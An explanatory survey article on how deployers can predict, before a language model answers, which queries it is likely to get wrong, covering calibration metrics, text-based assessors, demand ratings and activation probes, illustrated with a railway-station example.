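# Can AI developers warn users in advance which queries are likely to fail?

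## What a warning before the answer predicts and how it is scored

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question, and their wrong answers tend to read much like their right ones. Failure prediction means estimating how likely a model is to fail on a particular query. A query is anything the user sends, such as a question, an instruction, or a task for an agent, which is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser. A failure is an answer or completed task that does not pass a stated check, such as a comparison with a reference answer or a set of unit tests for code. An advance warning is a signal about the risk of failure that is available before the model generates its answer. The deployer, the organisation that offers the model to users, is usually the one able to give this warning, and it may not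 be the company that developed the model.

Scoring these warnings poses the same main difficulty as scoring weather forecasts. A forecast of a 40% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any one day, so evaluators have to score many forecasts together. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a way to do that in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, and researchers now apply his score to language models.

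### When a warning can come

Suppose a user asks an assistant in what year a small rural railway station closed. A warning could reach that user at four moments.

The earliest warning comes before the query exists, as a standing notice that the assistant is unreliable on, for example, minor local history. Such a notice is easy to provide, but it doesn't take the actual question into account. A warning can also come after the model has read the query but before it starts to answer. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, distinguish the uncertainty available at this point from the answer-level uncertainty that most earlier work measured. If the assistant then searches newspaper archives, a warning can come during the search, perhaps after the fifth failed attempt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion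 in LLM Evaluation*, point out that in such multi-step tasks the confidence signal determines whether the system acts, asks the user or stops, and that an overconfident mistake carries over into later steps. Finally, the warning can come with the finished answer, as in "1964, but check this."

One advantage of warning users after the model reads a query but before it writes an answer is that the warning can save the work of generating the answer. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to score a model's answers from its internal states. Generating an answer took 372 milliseconds on average, while scoring it added only about 0.2 milliseconds. The potential savings are larger for agents. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that agent workflows cost 5 to 25 times as much per query as a simple prompt.

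The other advantage of warning before the answer is that the user has not yet seen a fluent wrong one. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people gave their odds on a model's guess before and after interacting with the model. They moved towards the guess even when it was wrong, though less far than when it was right. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes a related effect, in which clear and fluent text feels more truthful. Catching an error does not seem to prevent misplaced trust later. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) resisted many of an unhelpful assistant's false claims, but if nobody confirmed their suspicion, they trusted it in the last round as much as other participants trusted a helpful assistant.

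People can still benefit from seeing the answer. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI analysis, even though some of their revisions seemed to reflect anchoring on whatever the analysis emphasized. An early warning might weaken that anchoring, but this is only a reasonable guess from these results.

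A warning given before the model answers can't use the answer as evidence. A finished answer may contradict its own working, or ten answers to the station question may name six different years, which is a sign that any one of them may be wrong.

### Failure is not misuse

Companies score queries in live products before or alongside the answer, but mostly for the risk of harm rather than the risk that the answer will fail. OpenAI offers a moderation model that scores text from 0 to 1 in each of several harm categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that automated classifiers check every request to that model. When one flags a request, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice. The page also has a standing notice that Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology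 research, because the classifiers would block so much of it.

So a system that scores each query and shows users a notice already exists and runs at scale, but its score does not predict whether the answer will be right. The station question, for example, is harmless, but the model may well fail it. With dangerous biology, the relation can even be reversed, since Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the model's ability to help as the reason for blocking such queries. The article also describes false alarms, in which people asking about lab results or symptoms were switched to another model. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

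Refusals make the two risks hard to tell apart, because "I can't help with that" may mean that the model is unable to answer or that its rules forbid it. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) and the newer taxonomy in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) both separate refusals that cite a lack of capability from those that cite the model's rules. The two kinds also overlap in models' internal states. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts, each with an unanswerable question, a forbidden request and an innocent prompt closely resembling both, and compared the internal states of six models while processing them. The shift from innocent to unanswerable and the shift from innocent to forbidden pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction). A classifier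 trained only to detect forbidden requests also identified unanswerable questions with 80 to 86% accuracy, while one trained only on unanswerable questions identified forbidden requests with 58 to 63% accuracy. A failure predictor trained on a model's refusals may therefore learn to predict which requests the model's rules forbid instead of which ones it is unable to answer.

### The success rate

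Language models usually draw each word at random from a distribution, so the same query can get different answers. Suppose the assistant is asked about the station a hundred times and gives the correct year sixty times and a wrong year forty times. Whether the model "fails this query" then has no yes-or-no answer, but we can measure how often it answers correctly. That share, here 60%, is the query's success rate.

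Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call it expected accuracy and define it as

$$\mu(x) = \Pr_{\hat y \sim f(\cdot\mid x)}\left[C(x,\hat y)=1\right],$$

where $x$ is the query, $\hat y$ is an answer drawn from the model $f$, and $C$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it does not. A single answer is a poor stand-in for this quantity. When the team took trivia questions on which one sampled answer from the model Olmo-3-7B was wrong, the success rates behind those wrong answers covered the whole range from 0 to 1. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts from the same problem: its method takes five answers per prompt and tries to predict which prompts hide failures that only deeper sampling would bring out.

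Chen and colleagues avoid the randomness by having the model pick its most probable next word at every step, which yields one fixed answer per query, and they label the query by that answer. The label is easy to obtain and unambiguous, and they present it as a heuristic indicator of what the model knows. However, a deployed assistant that samples its words may give the user a different answer from the one that was labelled.

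Measuring a success rate precisely requires many sampled answers. With $k$ answers, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/k}$. For the station question, that is about 0.05 with the 100 answers per query that Yang and colleagues used, but 0.22 with five, which would hardly distinguish a query the model is likely to get right from one it is likely to get wrong. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers per query from small models but only five from a larger one because of the expense.

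The success rate also depends on both the model and the query. On about 4,000 competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that difficulty ratings from real students' results predicted the model's failures less well than a predictor fitted to the model itself. Sampling settings had a limited effect. When Yang and colleagues made the sampling of three models less random, average accuracy changed by little more than a percentage point, and the order of individual queries mostly held, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.98.

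### Capability calibration

The proposal of Yang and colleagues is to judge a confidence score against the success rate and not against one answer. They call this capability calibration, and the older practice response calibration. Each comes with its own Brier score, which is an average squared error over $N$ queries. If $s_i$ is the predicted chance of success on query $i$, the two are

$$B_{\text{response}}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\bigl(s_i-C(x_i,\hat y_i)\bigr)^2,\qquad B_{\text{capability}}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\bigl(s_i-\mu_i\bigr)^2.$$

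Lower is better in both. Their main theorem says how the two relate once one averages the response version over the answers the model might have given:

$$B_{\text{capability}}=\mathbb{E}\left[B_{\text{response}}\right]-\frac1N\sum_i \mu_i(1-\mu_i).$$

The term on the right is the variance of correctness, or how much the model's results on a query vary from one attempt to the next. In the proof, the average of $(s-C)^2$ for a single query is $s^2-2s\mu+\mu$, because $C$ is always 0 or 1 and so equals its own square. Expanding $(s-\mu)^2$ gives $s^2-2s\mu+\mu^2$, and subtracting this from the average leaves $\mu-\mu^2$.

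The success rate on the station question is 0.6, so the ideal advance score is also 0.6. That score has zero error when compared with the success rate, but when compared with single answers it is off by 0.4 if the model is right and by 0.6 if the model is wrong. Its squared error therefore averages $0.6\times0.16+0.4\times0.36=0.24$. An overconfident score of 0.9 averages 0.33. The additional 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 gap between that score and the success rate. The other 0.24 comes from the model's inconsistency, and no forecast made from the query can remove it.

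The variance term does not contain $s$, so given enough answers, both Brier scores rank competing failure predictors in the same order. Using single answers only adds noise to the comparison. In simulations on 21 combinations of model and dataset, Yang and colleagues found that single-answer scoring could pick a different method in six of them. For the model gpt-oss-20b, it did so in 12.3% of trials on one mathematics set and 6.0% on another. A more serious problem is that developers may misinterpret the single-answer score, for example by taking 0.24 as a sign of a mediocre predictor when the predictor is perfect.

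This also affects users. If the deployer attaches a warning to the station question, the model will still answer correctly six times in ten. Each time it does, the warning is a false alarm, and better prediction would not prevent this.

Once the answer exists, the ideal score becomes 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The training compares the first confidence with the share of correct answers over repeated attempts, and the second with the result of that particular attempt. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% relative to the best method with a single confidence.

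### Ranking and calibration

A failure predictor can be good in two separate ways. It can score risky queries lower than safe ones, and its scores can match how often the model answers correctly.

The usual measure of ordering is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen query the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen query it got wrong. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts ties as half. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, then among queries with a score of 0.7, the model gets about 70% right. Researchers often report calibration as expected calibration error, which groups queries into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy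 across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of queries.

An invented example with ten queries shows how the two differ. The model has a success rate of 0.8 on each of queries 1 to 5 and 0.4 on each of queries 6 to 10. It answers every query once and happens to match those rates, getting four of the first five right and two of the last five. Three predictors scored the queries beforehand.

| Predictor | Score on queries 1–5 | Score on queries 6–10 | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier, single answers | Brier, success rates |
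|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Constant | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| True rate | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

AUROC is the share of right-wrong answer pairs that a predictor orders correctly, with each tie counted as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The true-rate predictor orders 12 correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 backwards, for a score of 17 out of 24, or 0.71. The inflated predictor keeps the same order and so gets the same 0.71, although anyone who read its 0.92 as a probability would be badly misled about queries that fail more often than not. The constant predictor ties on every pair, so it is useless for choosing which queries deserve a warning even though it is perfectly calibrated. Finlay and colleagues caution against using calibration error on its own for this reason. The Brier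 score is worse when a predictor is miscalibrated or can't tell queries apart, and its two columns differ by 0.20 in every row, as the theorem requires.

The true-rate predictor's AUROC of 0.71 is, on average, the highest that any score based on the query alone can reach on these queries. An AUROC of about 0.7 for an advance warning may therefore mean that the predictor is weak, or that it is good but the model gets the same query right on some attempts and wrong on others. Distinguishing the two requires sampling the model's answers to each query repeatedly.

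Both kinds of lopsided predictor occur in real data. Yang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-8B whether it could answer each of a set of trivia questions and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. Measured against the model's success rates, these scores had a Brier score of 0.325, worse than the 0.287 from random numbers. But they had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the success rates, so they still carried information about which questions the model was more likely to get right. The researchers then applied isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve to past results and replaces each raw score with the matching value on the curve. This lowered the Brier score to 0.148 and barely changed the rank correlation.

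The opposite happened with the same model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, reached a Brier score of 0.031, which looks very good, but its rank correlation with the success rate was only 0.03. The model gets only 3.1% of these questions right, so any method that always predicts almost certain failure will look accurate. Predicting a 3.1% chance of success on every question would have done at least as well, since the Brier score would not exceed 0.031 × 0.969, or about 0.030.

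Researchers disagree about whether to report ordering or calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures only ordering, because the confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ordering less useful for deployment. Much depends on how the score is used. A user who reads "60% likely to be correct" needs calibration, while a deployer who only wants to flag the riskiest tenth of queries needs a good ordering. A deployer who lets the model answer only the safer queries also needs to know what share of queries it answers (coverage) and what share of those answers are wrong (selective risk). Good ordering seems harder to get than calibration. A developer with labelled results on similar queries can correct the scale afterwards, but rescaling would not have fixed the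 SimpleQA probe's ordering. The labelled queries need to be similar because the probes that Yang and colleagues tested did not carry over reliably to other subjects.

AUROC also measures how much predictive power a warning loses by coming before the answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models state before and after answering, on 1,800 questions per subject. Confidence stated afterwards was nearly always the better predictor, usually by a modest margin. The margin was widest in mathematics, where the working gives the model the most evidence. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports hardly any loss. The models it trained to state their confidence first had AUROCs broadly comparable to those of methods that wait for the answer, across mathematics, code and factual questions. Some loss is to be expected on questions where a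 model's success rate is well away from 0 and 1, because a score given after the answer can distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

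## Predicting failure from the question and past results

Before a model answers, a deployer has the text of the query and can keep a record of which earlier queries the model got right. People are bad at forecasting from this sort of evidence. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites an online challenge in which people barely beat guessing when predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly. A trained predictor can learn from thousands of graded answers and doesn't need access to the model's internals.

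### How an assessor works

An assessor is a separate model that predicts failure from the query's text and another model's past results. Building and using one takes six steps:

1. Collect queries with known answers, as similar as possible to what users will send. For an assistant on local history, that might mean 10,000 questions about dates, places and people.
2. Run the model on all of them, ideally several times each.
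3. Grade the answers, recording 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. Turn each query into features, which are numbers that describe it, such as its length.
5. Fit a classifier that predicts the grades from the features, and test it on queries held back from the fitting.
6. Score each new query with the classifier before the main model runs.

A common classifier is logistic regression, which adds up the features with weights and squeezes the sum into a probability:

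$$a(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n)}}.$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the features of query $x$, and fitting sets the starting value $b$ and the weights $w$. Suppose the fit gives a starting value of 2.0, a weight of −1.0 for a question about an exact year and a weight of −0.6 for a question that names a small place. The question about the closed railway station has both features, so the sum is 0.4 and the predicted chance of success is 0.60. This happens to match the model's success rate on that question, but every other question about an exact year in a small place also gets 0.60, including those the model always answers correctly.

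Pacchiardi and colleagues built assessors for 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They combined four types of features, which represent text as numbers, with three classifiers. This gave 12 assessors per model and 492 in total. The features ranged from counts of short word sequences to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists. Most assessors did about as well as guessing. A few reached an AUROC near 0.7, and no type of feature was consistently best.

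*PredictaBoard* scores a model together with its assessor, because ranking models on predictability alone would put one that always fails in first place. One of its main measures is the share of queries a pair can accept while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. The best pairs did well with a limit of 20%, but the share fell sharply at 10%.

### Length and topic

Prompt length is about the easiest feature to measure, and on some tasks it helps predict failure. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models that had to write conclusions from given premises. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe of the model's internal states when applied to new data. Length helps there because more premises mean more work. It wouldn't help with the station question, which is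 short but hard.

Embeddings mostly capture a query's topic, and how useful that is depends on the mix of queries. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 16,108 queries from 20 benchmarks. An assessor using GloVe embeddings reached an average AUROC of 0.805. GloVe is older and simpler than some of the embeddings in *PredictaBoard*, so better features can't explain why this assessor did so much better than most of the *PredictaBoard* assessors.

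A likelier explanation is that the 20 benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-4o answered 98.9% of the date arithmetic questions correctly but only 27.2% of those in a chemistry benchmark. On a test with equal numbers of both, a predictor that could only recognise which benchmark a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.88. A general-purpose assistant could use this predictor to warn users about chemistry questions, but it would be useless in a product that only handles chemistry, because it would give every question the same score.

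### Rated demands

Zhou and colleagues also tried features that describe difficulty more directly. They had GPT-4o rate every query on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or above, covering abilities such as logical reasoning and attention as well as knowledge of broad fields. For example, a question about what someone falsely believes may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. One scale, volume, measures how many parts a query contains. If a model gets a single easy sum right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets ten such sums all right only about 60% of the time. Another feature measures how hard the answer is to guess, which separates open questions from multiple choice. GPT-4o's ratings were close to the consensus of five human raters, with an average agreement of 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect.

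The team fed these 19 numbers to a random forest, a classifier that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They compared it with the embedding-based assessor and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions. The training times come from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), a preprint with the same title.

| Input to the assessor | AUROC | Calibration error | Training time per model |
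|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 | 4 seconds on a laptop processor |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.032 | 160 seconds on a laptop processor |
| Full text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.043 | 300 hours on one GPU |

The ratings ordered queries as well as the fine-tuned model did, with better calibration and almost no training. They also performed better on benchmarks left out of the training data. However, the four seconds do not include the rating. A deployer must call a language model to rate every incoming query, which reduces the saving from warning early.

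Ratings can also help explain a warning. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. One distilled DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. School problems in the GSM8K benchmark typically have a demand of about 2, and the model solved 90.5% of them. It solved only 13.3% of a set of hard olympiad problems, which have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. So a deployer could tell the user that a question probably needs more mathematical reasoning than the model can manage, which is more useful than a percentage alone. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to train assessors and to diagnose when different reliability signals fail.

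### Rephrasing the query

Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, built a predictor called HalluciBot at the bank JPMorgan. Because a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each of 369,837 queries from 13 datasets in five very different ways. The same model then answered the original and each rewrite once. They labelled a query "hallucinatory" if any of the six answers was wrong, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text, to predict the label from the original query. The rewrites are needed only for training, so HalluciBot can score a new query without calling a large model.

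This label is strict. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, the chance of at least one error in six answers is $1-0.9^6$, or 47%. At 60%, as on the station question, it is 95%. About a fifth of the "hallucinatory" test queries had just one wrong answer out of six, and HalluciBot was particularly unreliable on such borderline cases. Developers therefore shouldn't show users its score as the chance that the next answer is wrong.

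On the test queries, HalluciBot had an accuracy of 69.5% and an F1 score of 76.0%. F1 combines precision, the share of warnings that are justified, with recall, the share of risky queries that get a warning. A predictor that warned about every query would have an accuracy of 59% and an F1 of 74%, because 59% of the test queries were labeled "hallucinatory". HalluciBot's ten-point gain in accuracy is useful, but its gain in F1 is less than two points. It caught 82.6% of the risky queries, but it also flagged about half of the queries that GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered correctly all six times.

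The format of the task helps predict failure. When the team added a tag stating whether the model would get a reference passage, a list of options or neither, accuracy on the validation queries rose from 64.1% to 73.0%. Watson and colleagues also used HalluciBot to choose better wordings and report 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions after rewriting. That figure counts a question as correct if any of several generated answers is correct, so a user who sees only one answer should expect lower accuracy.

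Query performance prediction is an older version of this problem from search engines. It means estimating how good a search's results will be when nobody has judged them. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Performance Predictors* that some methods work before the search, often using statistics about the document collection, and others examine the results. An anonymous draft, *VAP3*, applies the idea to language models as prompt performance prediction.

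The measures inspired by search did poorly. Some score how specific a prompt's terms are, on the theory that specific prompts are easier, and others measure how much rephrasings of the prompt differ from one another. On trivia questions they were 46% to 56% accurate, compared with 50% for random labels. Specific terms help a search engine narrow down the documents, but a language model may get the station question wrong partly because it is so specific.

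Trained classifiers did better in the same tests. One based on BERT, a small model similar to RoBERTa, predicted success on trivia with 66.0% accuracy. The draft's own method, which compares each prompt with its rephrasings, reached 69.3% on trivia and 73.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. These last two figures should be treated with caution, because always predicting success on trivia and failure on HotpotQA would have been about 67% and 77% accurate. This follows from the precision and recall reported with them, which imply that the language model got about 67% of the trivia prompts and 23% of the HotpotQA prompts right. The BERT classifier's results imply that 48% of trivia answers were correct, so the draft may not have tested the two methods on the same prompts. Always predicting failure would have been about 52% accurate at that rate, so the 66.0% is better evidence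 that a prompt's wording helps predict success.

### Difficulty that the wording does not show

In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier to predict whether Qwen 3.5 4B, a model small enough for a laptop, would answer a question correctly. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, but only 0.53, barely better than guessing, on MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the lower score on MedQA, since the classifier had 10,178 training questions for MedQA and only 2,188 for BBH.

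Alkiek and colleagues attribute the gap to what makes the questions difficult in each set. Several BBH tasks, such as tracking objects as they change places, come in versions with three, five or seven objects. The number of objects is in the text, and more objects mean more steps where the model can go wrong. The text also shows which of the sixteen tasks a question belongs to, and some tasks are probably harder than others. Two medical questions, by contrast, can have the same length and vocabulary while the model has learned the decisive fact for only one of them, and the wording doesn't show which. A probe of the model's internal state did better than the text classifier on both sets, but its score on MedQA was still only 0.63.

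Separate experiments in *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) support this account. The researchers predicted a model's success from a different model's internal representation of the question, which cannot contain information found only in the first model. On full test sets, this mostly worked about as well as using the first model's own representation. One reason is that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On questions that only one of the two models got right, predictions from the different model's representation were consistently worse than those from the first model's own for factual questions, but not for mathematics.

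An outside predictor can therefore score well by learning which questions are hard for language models in general, but it will tend to miss when one model knows a fact that others do not. Text-based warnings therefore suit long calculations and puzzles better than looking up facts. For example, a local history assistant might warn users about every minor railway station, including those whose closing dates the model has memorised.

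### Models reached only through an API

Many deployers use another company's model through an API, an interface that takes a query and returns an answer. They usually can't read the model's internal activations, but they can collect and grade its answers, which is all they need to train an assessor. Watson and colleagues trained HalluciBot on graded answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Deployers can also run the assessor before sending a query to the model, so they don't pay the provider for queries they redirect.

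The main drawback is that an assessor has to be updated whenever the provider replaces the model. Its training data describe the old model, so it will go on warning about queries that the new one can handle. To update it, the deployer has to run the new model on the collected queries and grade its answers. For HalluciBot, that would mean regenerating about 2.2 million answers, and the originals came from a model that is now several generations old. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention using a single assessor that pools results from many models and needs fewer graded answers from each new one.

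Developers also cannot easily tell beforehand whether the new model will be easier to predict. *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction* (2024) found that prediction errors were larger for larger models, possibly because those models' scores covered a wider range. Zhou and colleagues instead measured how well predictions ranked successes above failures. They found GPT-4o the most predictable of their 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the much older Davinci-002.

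Demand ratings reduce the work of updating because they describe the query, not the model. The deployer can keep the old ratings and needs only new graded answers and a few seconds of training. But the queries can become too easy. The collection that Zhou and colleagues used has very few good items at level 5 or above, and OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, already answered 84.3% of it correctly. A much stronger model would leave an assessor few failures to learn from, so the deployer would also have to find harder queries.

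## Predicting failure from the model's internal activations

Two questions about when railway stations closed can look alike to an assessor even when the model has learned only one of the dates. The difference may still show in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading the question. A probe learns from graded examples which activations tend to come before a wrong answer.

### Why the last token matters

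A language model splits a query into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Satisfies*, write the update as

$$h_i^{(\ell)}=h_i^{(\ell-1)}+a_i^{(\ell)}+m_i^{(\ell)},$$

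where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a small network that processes each token separately, and earlier research suggests that these networks store facts. Most probes take $h$ at a single layer as their input.

Each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole query. The model also computes the first word of its answer from that vector. Given the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays", a model seems to retrieve "basketball" while processing the name, and attention then carries it to the last token.

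Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether errors are more common when this transfer is weak. They asked Llama-2 models for the birth years of basketball players and measured how much the attention layers transferred from the player's name to the last token. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 6% of questions correctly in the fifth with the least transfer and 65% in the fifth with the most. Fame probably explains part of this difference, since the models did better on famous players and the attention patterns also predicted how famous a player was.

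The activations most useful for prediction seem to come late in the prompt. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) placed probes at 20 positions along each prompt to predict whether the model would refuse. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. In a chat system, the last tokens are usually markers that the software adds after the user's text to open the assistant's turn, so developers often try probes at several of these positions.

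### Building a probe

As with an assessor, the developer first runs the model on queries with known answers and grades the results. The developer also saves the vector for each query's last token at every layer as the model processes the query.

The developer then has to choose a layer, usually by fitting one probe per layer and comparing the probes on validation queries not used in the fitting. Early layers tend to do badly, but the best layer varies. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results from the deepest layers of Llama2-7B, while *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) reports them mostly near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. The final test needs a third set of queries, because the chosen probe's score on the validation queries would overstate its performance.

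The simplest way to fit a probe is the difference-of-means score. The developer averages the activations of the queries that the model got right, averages those of the queries it got wrong, and measures where a new query falls along the line between the two averages. In the notation of Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, who found 2,560 graded trivia questions enough to match the results from 48,540,

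$$w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ are the averages for right and wrong answers, $\mu$ is the point halfway between them, and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for successes and (1, −1) for failures. Then $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the halfway point is (2.5, 1). If the station question has the activation (2, 2), it lies (−0.5, 1) from the halfway point, and its score is (−0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 0.5. The average success scores 2.5 and the average failure −2.5, so a score of 0.5 weakly predicts success. A query at (6, −1) is far from the station question but also scores 0.5, because moving at right angles to the line between the two averages doesn't change the score.

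This score ranks queries but isn't a probability of success. Logistic regression can estimate that probability using the same formula as for an assessor, but with the numbers in the activation instead of the features of the text. If fitting gives a starting value of −1.84 and weights of 0.48 and 0.64, the sum for the station question is 0.40 and its predicted chance of success is 0.60.

Those weights happen to point along the line between the averages, but logistic regression can produce weights that point in another direction. If the second number varies widely among both successes and failures, logistic regression can give it less weight, whereas the difference of means doesn't account for spread. But a real probe has thousands of weights, so with only a few hundred graded queries it can fit chance patterns in the data. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for large weights.

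### How much activations add to the text

In an early demonstration in 2024, Ji and colleagues used a small neural network as a probe to predict whether Llama2-7B would hallucinate. Its average accuracy was 84% across 15 kinds of task, from translation to number conversion. The probe took 0.05 seconds per query, compared with 3.37 seconds to generate an answer. However, the team labeled the responses using three automatic measures and kept only the responses on which all three agreed. This excluded ambiguous cases that a deployed probe would also have to handle.

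A probe's accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the activations were necessary. Afzal and colleagues compared their probe with a BERT classifier given only the text, using two models and three sets of mathematics problems, each balanced so that guessing would be 50% accurate. Before the model wrote anything, the probe was 60.0% to 76.4% accurate. It beat BERT in all six combinations of model and problem set, but only by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. In five of the six, BERT achieved more than half of the probe's improvement over guessing.

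### Internal Confidence

Chen and colleagues' method, Internal Confidence, doesn't require training a probe. It adds an instruction to the query asking the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" on whether it can answer accurately. The method then applies the model's output matrix, which converts a vector into scores for possible next words, to the last token's vector at the last layer. This gives a probability of "Yes" without the model having to write a reply.

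The method then applies the same matrix to earlier layers and to the few tokens before the last, producing a grid of probabilities. Chen and colleagues do this because the most informative point is not always the last one. With Llama-8B on the school problems of GSM8K, it was at layer 27, a few layers before the end. Finding that point for every model would require graded examples, so they take a weighted average centred on the last layer and last token. The weight of layer $j$, when $i$ is the last layer, is

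$$\delta_j=\frac{e^{-\alpha(i-j)^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\alpha(i-k)^2}}.$$

With the paper's setting of $\alpha=1$, the last layer gets about 72% of the weight, the second-to-last 27%, and the third-to-last 1%. Tokens get weights in the same way, so the last layer at the last token contributes about half of the final score.

Averaged over GSM8K and two sets of factual questions, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.64 for one with 8 billion and 0.67 for one with 14 billion. The plain probability of "Yes" had AUROCs of 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61 for the same models. On GSM8K, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per query with the largest model, while five methods that score finished answers took between 10 and 181 seconds and ranked queries slightly less well.

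These are still weak predictors, and they can be badly calibrated. On trivia questions, the largest model's scores had a calibration error of 0.27. A deployer who wanted to show users a percentage would need graded queries to recalibrate the scores, which would remove much of the advantage of not training a probe.

### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran the most detailed test of probes on mathematics and code. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings; a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons at length; and several small Qwen models. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, the harder MATH set, and two US school competitions, the AMC and the more difficult AIME. The programming tasks came from LiveCodeBench. The team compared linear probes with three alternatives: the query's word count, a model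 based on which words the query contains, and a small neural network given the same activations as the linear probes.

A linear probe predicted whether the smallest mathematics model's single most likely answer was right, with an average AUROC of 0.84. Predictors using word content and length reached 0.64 and 0.61, respectively. Most of the team's other mathematics results concern a majority vote, the most common of five answers. A user who gets one sampled answer faces more randomness than those figures reflect.

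The AMC problems come with difficulty ratings based on which students solved which problems, so the team could train probes to predict either the human rating or the model's own success rate. The probes predicted the human rating much better, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. Noisy labels may explain part of the gap for GPT-OSS-20B, whose success rate was estimated from five answers per problem, but the Qwen models had 50 answers per problem and their probes still reached only 0.64.

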